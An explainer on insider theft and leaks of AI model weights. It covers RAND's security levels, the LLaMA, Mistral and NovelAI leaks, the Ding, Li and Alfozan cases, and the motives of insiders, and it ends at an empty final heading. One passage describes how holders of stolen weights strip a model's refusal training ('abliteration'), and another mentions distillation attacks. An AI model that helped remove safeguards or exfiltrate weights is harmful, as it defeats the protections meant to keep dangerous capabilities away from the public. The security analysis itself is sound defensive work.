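# Insider theft and resale of AI model weights

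## What are model weights, and who can reach them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. The developer stores them in a file, and anyone with a copy of that file and suitable computers can run the model. Insider theft happens when someone with authorised access to the file, or to the systems around it, copies it without permission. Insiders include employees, contractors, vendors and the staff of partner firms. A thief might use the copy, give it to a government or try to sell it.

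Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to their *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts. Assessments of the danger therefore rest mostly on expert judgement and on comparisons with leaks and with thefts of other secrets.

### What the file contains

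Current general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass text, images or sound, encoded as numbers, through layers of small processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training starts with useless weights. The network produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage takes weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then adjust the weights further, in post-training, so that the model follows instructions but refuses some of them.

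Engineers call each learned number a parameter, and the size of the file follows from a multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

One trillion parameters at two bytes each make a 2-terabyte file. Developers can also store the numbers less precisely. Using one byte each, for instance, halves the file but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The US research organisation RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, put the largest models of the time in the terabytes and expected them to grow. RAND saw this size as an advantage for defenders, because a huge file is easier to watch and harder to copy unnoticed. The model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) is so much smaller that an engineer can take it out of the building by memorising it.

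Weights are worth stealing because they hold the results of nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions. The money buys chip time and data, and the weights also reflect any techniques the researchers discovered along the way. Anyone rebuilding the model from scratch would have to assemble all of that again.

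Running a stolen model takes far fewer resources than training one. According to RAND, a thief with the file needs enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the file's structure. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024 and indicate only the order of magnitude. A terabyte-sized model also won't fit on a home computer, so a lone employee would probably have to rent machines or find a partner who has them, while a state or a rival company could get them easily.

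Someone who holds the weights can run the model and also alter it, by training it a little further on examples they choose ("fine-tuning"). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of research know-how, compares stolen weights with stolen training methods. Weights give their holder a working capability at once, with no further research. A training method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that thief can apply it to every later model, so the report rates some methods as strategically more valuable than any single model. Know-how is also spread across code, documents and people's memories, whereas a developer can keep weights in one place under guard.

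### Where the copies sit

How closely a developer guards the file depends on how it offers the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so there is nothing to steal. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file and lets others use the model only through a service or under contract. Security professor Justin Cappos, quoted in the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a closed-weight model to a helper whose dealings with you are controlled by a company, and an open-weight model to a helper you take home.

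Even a closed model moves between environments. RAND lists five that need protection, and a successful model may pass through all of them.

During training, the engineers who run the job and the administrators of the computers can usually reach the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers own those computers and others rent them from specialised providers. When developers rent, the provider's technicians also work close to the weights.

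The research environment comes next. Staff there fine-tune and test the trained model, and they have better reasons than anyone else to want the file itself. Some of the models they handle are more dangerous than the public release. Transformer, in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, reports that researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of the released ones. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

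Internal use involves a much larger group, since programmers, analysts and managers across the company may work with a model long before its release. Nearly all of them only send it requests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that internal models increase the damage a malicious insider can do and are attractive to steal. But it judges that they are no easier for outside hackers to target than publicly deployed models, and may be harder.

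Many more people can have access to the secrets around a model than to its weights. In a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with the company said that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that the shared code repository does not contain the weights. Outsiders cannot check this, but keeping the weights out of shared code is common sense.

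Once the model is offered as a public service, customers use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Some services also show how likely the model rated each possible next token, or let customers fine-tune a version that stays on the provider's machines. Customers never receive the file containing the weights. The people close to that file are the engineers who keep the service running and, if the developer rents capacity, the cloud company's staff. Heavy demand requires many servers, and every server that answers requests needs all or part of the weights.

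The last environment is a customer's own premises, where the customer runs the model itself. This makes the customer a custodian, meaning any organisation that holds a copy of the weights, whether or not it developed the model. The customer's administrators control the machines, so the developer depends on the loyalty and care of people it did not hire.

### Reading the file and using the model

In all five places, the most important difference is between reading the whole file and sending the model requests. Someone who can read the file can copy the model, while someone who can only send requests gets one answer at a time, through a channel that the developer can log and cut off. RAND notes that most work with weights does not require free read access, so a developer can put a narrow software interface between its staff and the file. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about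 how far to restrict access. Some wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

A list of authorised readers also leaves out some people who could reach the file. An administrator without permission to read the weights may still control the system that grants it. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes moving from a modest level of access to a higher one, and an insider already has some access to start from.

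The same distinction separates three kinds of incident that news reports tend to confuse. Theft means taking a copy of the weights without permission. A leak is the release of a copy beyond the people allowed to have it, whatever the motive, so a researcher who received the file legitimately and then posted it online has leaked it without stealing it. An incident is both a theft and a leak if the thief publishes the weights. Unauthorised use means using a model without permission and without obtaining its weights, such as by running it through a colleague's account.

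Distillation belongs with unauthorised use, though it is the form closest to theft. It means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among the ways to attack weights, which makes sense for a defender worried about losing capabilities by any route. In a study of insiders, it is better to treat distillation separately, because a distiller needs only an account and ends up with an imitation instead of the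 original.

### Kinds of insider

Unlike an outside attacker, who has to break in, an insider already has valid credentials and knows the systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, makes this point about both poisoned training data and stolen weights. But insiders have different intentions.

A malicious insider chooses to take the weights or to help somebody else take them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that money troubles, foreign recruitment or ideology may lead an employee to do this. RAND adds candidates placed in the company by an outside group, who are malicious from the first day. A coerced insider acts under threat. RAND lists extortion separately from bribery, which is useful because a coerced employee, unlike a bribed one, may want to be caught,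 or at least helped.

Careless insiders intend no harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation or at conferences among the major risks to research know-how. Two terabytes of weights can't leak that way, but an employee can expose a password or leave an extra copy on a badly protected machine, which an outsider can then use to steal the weights. RAND reports that the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

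RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their ratings of how feasible particular methods are, including bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, varied widely.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system can probably stop attacks of that category.

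| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical examples | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Left out |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Left out |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Included |
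| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | Included |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first | Included |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for insider theft. RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model and says they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore follow good ordinary security practice throughout and still have no effective defense against theft by its own staff.

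SL3 does not fully address insider theft either. RAND's OC categories describe operations and the resources behind them, and each category includes the abilities of those below it. An angry engineer acting alone falls under OC3. If the same engineer works for an intelligence service, the operation has that service's money, tools and patience, which puts it at OC4 or OC5 by RAND's definitions.

The levels summarise expert opinion, and no one has tested them against a series of real thefts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still use the scale but call its levels WSL1 to WSL5, with the W standing for "weight".

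### What a stolen copy costs

A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy but loses exclusivity, since a rival can now offer or build on the same model without paying to train it. *AI Security Priorities* calls weights "potentially worth billions" but shows no calculation, so the training cost is the more reliable figure. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

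The main loss for the public is the safeguards. Filters that block dangerous requests, logs, and staff who close abusers' accounts are all outside the weights file, so a stolen copy comes without them. Post-training also teaches a model to refuse some requests. That training is stored in the weights and remains in the copy, but the holder can remove it with further training or by "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the founder of one AI security firm told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. A thief who took a helpful-only version from the research environment could skip this step. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves, unlike legitimate developers, have no reputation to protect and no regulator to answer to. People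 who hold a model's weights can also search them for weaknesses that carry over to similar closed models still in service.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. If the thief publishes them, hosting sites can take them down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file keeps it. If the thief keeps them private, the developer may never learn how many copies exist. The developer also can't repair stolen copies, so a flaw it fixes in its own service remains in all of them.

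How much a theft harms the public depends on what anyone can already download. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. More recently, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, told CBS News that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top closed models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks. This suggests that the added danger from a stolen model shrinks as open models catch up with it, and is greatest when the model is newly trained or its developer has judged it too dangerous to release.

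## Have the weights of leading models been stolen or leaked?

No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed-weight model. But weights have leaked at least three times since 2022, and several employees of AI companies have faced court cases over other secrets.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they were synthesising existing research, so their finding covers only published evidence. The insider cases that reached the courts in 2026 don't contradict it, because they concern chip designs, internal documents and recorded conversations. The unauthorised use of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos doesn't contradict it either, and nor does any distillation campaign, because using or imitating a model doesn't give someone its weights.

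On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, wrote to five AI companies to ask what attempted thefts they knew of. Full answers would be very useful, because companies usually don't disclose the attempts they stop. But the letters have no legal force, so the companies can decline to answer, answer in general terms, or ask him to keep the details confidential. The letters are not evidence that any theft occurred.

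### Three leaks

The best-known leak was of Meta's LLaMA, a family of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta announced the models in late February 2023 and let researchers at universities, public bodies and companies apply for the weights. It decided case by case, and successful applicants downloaded the files under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

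Meta has never publicly named the leaker. The files probably came from an approved applicant, or from someone an applicant had shared them with. That would make the leaker an insider, though not a Meta employee. Meta relied on applicants' agreement not to share the weights. No technical barrier prevented sharing, so each approval added another person who could leak them.

The four models were also small enough to download overnight on a good home connection. They have 118 billion parameters in total, which take up about 236 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training the largest of the four took roughly 2,000 specialised chips three weeks.

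Within two weeks of the leak, programmers had compressed the smaller models enough to run them on ordinary laptops. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how the company had weighed the risk of a leak. A month later, Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Outsiders can't tell how much the leak contributed to that decision. The leak's effects are also hard to isolate because Meta had already given the same files to many researchers, some of whom built well-known models on them.

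In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tested it found that it answered much like the commercial models of Mistral, a French developer, and speculated for several days about its origin. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model.

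The customer had the file legitimately. Mistral was a young company that wanted to start working quickly with a few selected clients, and it had given them a model to run themselves. Even a strict contract with the customer could do little to stop one of its employees from uploading a file they could already read. The leaked copy was compressed. Seventy billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the largest uploaded version stored them in about five bits each and came to less than 50 gigabytes. The copy carried a watermark, though Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used it to find the source.

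Mistral made no serious attempt to recall the model. Mensch responded publicly on Hugging Face by jokingly suggesting that the uploader might consider giving credit. Hobbyists kept the files, converted them back into a higher-precision format and merged them with other models. Mistral could be relaxed about this because, by Mensch's account, it had built the model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights were already public, and had since moved on to better models. A developer that lost its newest model this way would have much more to lose and would probably not joke about it.

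The oldest of the three cases was a break-in at NovelAI, a small US company that sells AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures. The company launched an anime-style image generator at the start of October 2022. Within days, a BitTorrent download of roughly 50 gigabytes containing its source code and model weights appeared on 4chan. NovelAI announced that on 6 October someone had breached its GitHub account and "secondary repositories". It described the loss as proprietary software and source code, and said it was investigating.

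The weights were taken from NovelAI's own storage after its access controls failed. The company has not publicly attributed the breach to an employee, so this looks like a theft by an outsider followed by a leak. Because the weights were kept in or near the code repositories, one intrusion exposed both. The files spread quickly among people who generate images at home, who merged the model with others until its descendants were among the most popular anime generators. NovelAI stayed in business and trained new models.

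If NovelAI's account is right, someone stole its model weights in 2022, and the theft is public. That seems to contradict the finding for December 2025, probably because the finding has a narrower scope. Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited their report to risks "at the frontier" of general-purpose AI. NovelAI was a smaller company, and its product was a specialised version of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone could already download. NovelAI's own statement also did not mention weights. The finding therefore supports a narrower claim than its wording may suggest, namely that no theft of a frontier model has been publicly confirmed.

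None of the three leaks involved a developer's most closely guarded model. Meta was already giving LLaMA to selected people, and Mistral and NovelAI had each retrained an open model. The files were also small by current standards. A 2-terabyte model is about 40 times as large as the Mistral or NovelAI download. The leaks are good evidence that weights spread too widely to be recovered once somebody posts them, and that licences and contracts don't stop everyone. They are weaker evidence about what would happen to a file that only a few dozen people can read and that never leaves guarded machines.

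### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The most complete record of employee behaviour inside a leading company comes from a criminal case that did not involve weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where Google trains its models. In May 2022 he began uploading files to a personal account on Google's cloud service, and he continued for about a year.

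The material described how to build and run an AI supercomputer. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, it included detailed designs for Google's Tensor Processing Units (chips made for AI), software that coordinates thousands of chips during training, and a custom network card that links them at high speed. A company with these plans, unlike one with a copy of the weights, would still have had to make or buy the hardware and train its own model.

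Reports of how much was taken differ because prosecutors counted different things at different stages. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 confidential files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the expanded indictment of 2025 cited more than 1,000 unique files, and that the evidence at trial concerned more than 2,000 pages. Even at a generous 10 megabytes each, 1,000 files would total only 10 gigabytes, or 0.5% of a 2-terabyte set of weights. The case shows that an engineer could move valuable documents out of Google for a year, but not that he could have moved the weights of a leading model past the same monitoring.

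Ding had business interests that he didn't disclose to Google. Prosecutors said that Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make him chief technology officer a few weeks after the uploads began, and that he took part in its investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large models. A Zhisuan document, quoted in the indictment and reported by Mint, mentions experience with Google's computing platform and a plan to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office.

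According to the original indictment, Google did not detect any of Ding's uploads until early December 2023, when it noticed a further one and questioned him. Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, about nineteen months after the first of them. Several safeguards had failed: the monitoring of outgoing files, the badge system, which did not record who was carrying a badge, and the rule that staff declare outside work.

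In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage, unlike trade-secret theft, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence on that point and let the other seven stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The prosecution had shown ties to Chinese companies, and in 2023 Ding had applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government, but the judge found too little evidence that he had the government in mind between May 2022 and April 2023.

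On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each of the trade-secret counts carried a maximum of ten years. But the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, NDTV Profit reports, and the judge went above it because he thought that range did not fully reflect the seriousness of what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, a $25,000 fine.

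After Ding was sentenced, the US imposed sanctions in October 2026 on five Chinese entities that it linked to the theft, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Xuechen Li and the suits by xAI

A company can also sue without waiting for prosecutors. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and said it had noticed the copying when it reviewed its security logs. Early in the case, a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. An order of that kind preserves the situation while a court considers the claims, and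 does not settle whether they are true.

About a month after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI. *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (Chen, 2026) treats the two suits as separate. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the OpenAI suit with prejudice on 15 June 2026, which means xAI can't file the same claims again, though it can appeal. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate trade secrets, according to *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

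The dismissal concerned OpenAI's liability and left xAI's claims against Li undecided, so it neither cleared Li nor established that nobody took anything. An employee may carry files to a new job without the new employer asking for them or knowing about them. In any estimate of how often rivals pay for stolen AI secrets, this case should count as an accusation that failed in court.

### The recording device at OpenAI

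On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that draws on the Financial Times. On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

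The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) recounts how, according to the complaint, investigators connected Alfozan to the device. The clearest security gap was the lack of a camera in the conference room, but cameras elsewhere had recorded him near it nearly a dozen times in September, although he wasn't authorized to enter it or join meetings there. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which, according to the FBI, filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. Days before the arrest, staff also opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identification and a similar device. With his ordinary access, he could get near the room and use an internal search tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars.

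Prosecutors have since said, according to Antena 3, that his personal laptop held more than 160 hours of audio and that he recorded dozens of meetings within three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. They also accuse him of photographing a confidential document about a deal with another company. In an earlier filing, they said the device that staff found was installed on 28 September, two days before its discovery. If both statements are accurate, he made most of the recordings before that device was in place, and nobody at OpenAI noticed at the time.

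Prosecutors and his lawyers disagree about why he wanted the recordings. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors claim he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to return to Saudi Arabia and join an AI initiative, and that he planned to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. He was due to fly to Riyadh three days after the arrest. His lawyers say he was an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and that the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

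A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October (World Journal, *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*). He faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. In the week of 17 November, Chhabria, the judge in the Ding case, set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Later in November another judge, Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse said the case so far contained "no spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The week before, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for another country's government. At the hearing, however, a prosecutor said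 investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are compatible, since an engineer can possess confidential material without having stolen it. The defence plans to ask for a later trial date.

A microphone can't capture a terabyte of model weights, so even if prosecutors prove everything, this will be a case about know-how and business plans. It is relevant to weights because of the access involved. The accused was a well-paid staff engineer, and the alleged recording went undetected until somebody looked behind a television.

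In all three cases, the weakest part of the accusation has been the employee's alleged link to a government or rival company. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. Lin found that xAI had not tied OpenAI to Li's alleged conduct. In Alfozan's case, the US attorney general spoke in October of a serious threat to national security, but by late November prosecutors could offer no evidence of espionage. Early official statements and corporate complaints are therefore a poor guide to who commissions such thefts, if anyone does.

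| Case | Asset | Insider's role | Detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and source code of an image generator | None identified; the company reported a breach | Files appeared online | Copies spread; company stayed in business |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights of four language models | Probably an approved outside researcher | Link appeared on a message board | Takedown requests; successor published openly |
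| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older language model | Employee of an early-access customer | Files appeared on Hugging Face | Company confirmed the leak; copies stayed in circulation |
| Ding, Google | Chip designs and supercomputer software | Software engineer | Later upload, then news of his own company | Seven convictions stand; sentence of just under a year; appeal under way |
| Li, xAI | Alleged: confidential files about Grok | Engineer leaving for a rival | By xAI's account, a review of security logs | Suit against OpenAI dismissed; that ruling left the claims against Li undecided |
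| Alfozan, OpenAI | Alleged: recordings of internal meetings | Engineer | Check of a conference room | Not-guilty plea; released on bond; trial date of 20 January 2027 |

### Undetected, undisclosed and settled thefts

All three leaks became known because somebody posted the files publicly. A theft is harder to notice if the thief keeps the weights or passes them privately to a single buyer. The developer's service runs as before, so the developer has to find the theft in its logs, if it kept the right ones and somebody reads them. Google is among the companies best equipped to do this, but it took about nineteen months to find Ding's first uploads, and it found them only after he drew attention to himself with another upload and a pitch to investors. An employee with no start-up to promote might have stayed hidden much longer.

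A company that does discover a theft may also keep it secret. The New York Times revealed in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board, but they didn't tell the public because no customer or partner data had been taken. They didn't tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual. The decision may have been reasonable, but it was left to the company, and other companies may have kept similar incidents secret.

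Disclosure laws still leave developers much discretion over whether to report a theft. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights to the state if it results in death or bodily injury. Almost no theft would meet that condition in its first weeks. The state also keeps the individual reports confidential.

Other cases never reach court. A company that catches an employee with copied files can take back the laptop, get a signed promise that no copies remain, and let the person go under a confidentiality agreement. That way it avoids telling customers and investors that its security failed, or describing its secrets in a lawsuit. Nobody has counted such settlements. Public cases probably over-represent those with a foreign connection, because they interest prosecutors, and those involving a hated rival, because employers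 are more willing to sue. They are therefore a poor sample for estimating what the typical insider wants.

A small calculation shows how little can be read into an empty record. Suppose that each theft has the same chance *p* of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that *n* thefts all stay hidden is then:

chance of an empty record = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one theft in five becomes public, the chance that three thefts would all stay secret is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If half become public, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true one. The lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that no theft has happened only if most thefts become public.

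The value of *p* also depends on what the thief does next. If the thief publishes a leading model, people will notice within days, as they did with the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. If the thief sells it, each additional buyer raises the risk that someone talks or offers a service that people recognise. An intelligence agency that copies a model for its own use has strong reasons to keep the theft secret and much experience in keeping secrets. The lack of public cases therefore makes it fairly unlikely that stolen copies of leading models are circulating widely, but it is very weak evidence about whether one or two states already have them.

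## Why would an insider take weights, and who recruits insiders?

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed weight theft, so the motives for stealing weights have to be inferred. The best evidence comes from people accused of taking other secrets from AI companies and people convicted of spying on governments. Most of those accused at AI companies were moving to another job or starting their own company. Convicted spies most often wanted money, and more than half offered their secrets without being recruited.

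### Motives at AI companies

Career ambition is the best-documented motive. Linwei Ding took Google's files while pursuing business interests in China, and xAI accuses Xuechen Li of copying files as he prepared to move to OpenAI. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also cites a lawsuit in which Yahoo accused an engineer of copying source code soon after receiving a job offer from a competitor.

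Insiders who steal to advance their careers don't need a recruiter or a buyer, only a belief that the files will help them in their next job. Designs and code suit that purpose better than weights, because an engineer can reuse an idea without attracting notice, while an employer that ran a rival's stolen model would have the evidence on its own servers. Career ambition may therefore explain thefts of know-how better than thefts of weights. A founder who needs a working model quickly and doesn't expect to end up in court would be an exception. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, pointed out in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that a thief can put stolen AI code to use faster than stolen chip secrets, which still require the means to build hardware.

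Money is part of any job offer, but none of these cases has shown an outsider paying cash for an AI company's files. Engineers at the leading companies are also expensive to bribe, since many hold shares they would lose if caught.

Evidence for grievance as a motive is thin. The TrojAI report cites, through Reuters, a Chinese news report that an intern allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Little is known about why, and the case involved sabotage rather than theft, but it suggests that even a junior insider may be able to reach important systems.

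Accusations, including those against Ding, have cited loyalty to a state as a motive, but no verdict that still stands has done so. Axios warns of employees whose authoritarian home governments pressure them into spying, but gives no example from an AI company.

The Mistral leak, the clearest case of an insider releasing weights, fits none of these motives. If the company was right to blame a customer's over-enthusiastic employee, that person may just have wanted to share something exciting.

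### Motives of convicted spies

There are more government cases. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who took secrets or other resources from the US Department of Defense. All were arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers independently coded each case from public sources, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers found at least one motive for 79 of the 83, and an average of two.

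| Motive | Defence cases (of 79) | Cases at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 40 | No proven cash payment in the cases above |
| Ideology | 25 | None in the cases above |
| Career | 13 | Ding; alleged for Li and the Yahoo engineer |
| Revenge | 13 | No established theft |
| Excitement or fame | 11 | Possibly the Mistral leak |
| Divided loyalty between countries | 9 | Alleged links, but no espionage conviction that stands |
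| Blackmail | 5 | None in the cases above |

Only 21 of the 83 money cases involved any of the financial warning signs, such as debt, listed in US security-clearance rules, and Jaros and colleagues concluded that the motive was greed. Motives could also change. One offender started out seeking revenge, got it, and carried on for the money.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Money was a motive for 45% of those who began in the 1980s but 28% of the 67 who began in 1990 or later. Divided loyalties came second in the later group, at 22%. Sixty-eight per cent of that group received no payment, although a quarter of them were caught before they could pass anything on, so some may have hoped for money.

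Herbig's 28% is well below the 51% in the defence study, but the two studies cover different periods and offences. They also come from the same Pentagon research centre and probably share many cases, so they are not independent checks on each other. Money is the most common motive in both, but its decline since the 1980s suggests that a company that relies on Cold War cases and plans only for bribery will overlook much of the risk.

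### RAND's five human routes

RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, and five of them work through people. It illustrates these five with cases from espionage and business, none of which involves an AI company.

"Bribes and cooperation" covers anyone who helps willingly, whether for money, as a favour or out of conviction. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen of the FBI said he spied purely for money, though people who knew him suspected other reasons too.

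In extortion, the recruiter threatens the employee or the employee's family instead of offering a reward. Ukrainian intelligence officers, for example, have reportedly faced Russian threats to kill their families unless they spied. Recruiters can also draw someone into a minor breach of the rules and later threaten to expose it. An employee who reports the breach early removes that threat, so a company that punishes every confession harshly helps recruiters.

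In candidate placement, an outside group chooses and prepares a person before they apply for the job. The Soviet Union recruited Kim Philby while he was a student at Cambridge, and he rose to a senior post in British intelligence. RAND's other examples include a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. Her case is weaker evidence, because the accusation doesn't show that anyone placed her in the company.

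The remaining two routes go through the organisation itself. An investor, donor or business partner may use financial or legal leverage to obtain access that looks legitimate, perhaps without the company realising. RAND cites the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used ordinary business with American companies to steal trade secrets. Alternatively, some or all of the company's leaders may knowingly approve the access, possibly in return for payment. RAND's example is Carnivore, an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic with a court's permission, which only loosely resembles a company secretly selling access. Under either route, the employee who hands over the files may be following instructions, so personal loyalty offers no protection.

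### Recruiters in disguise

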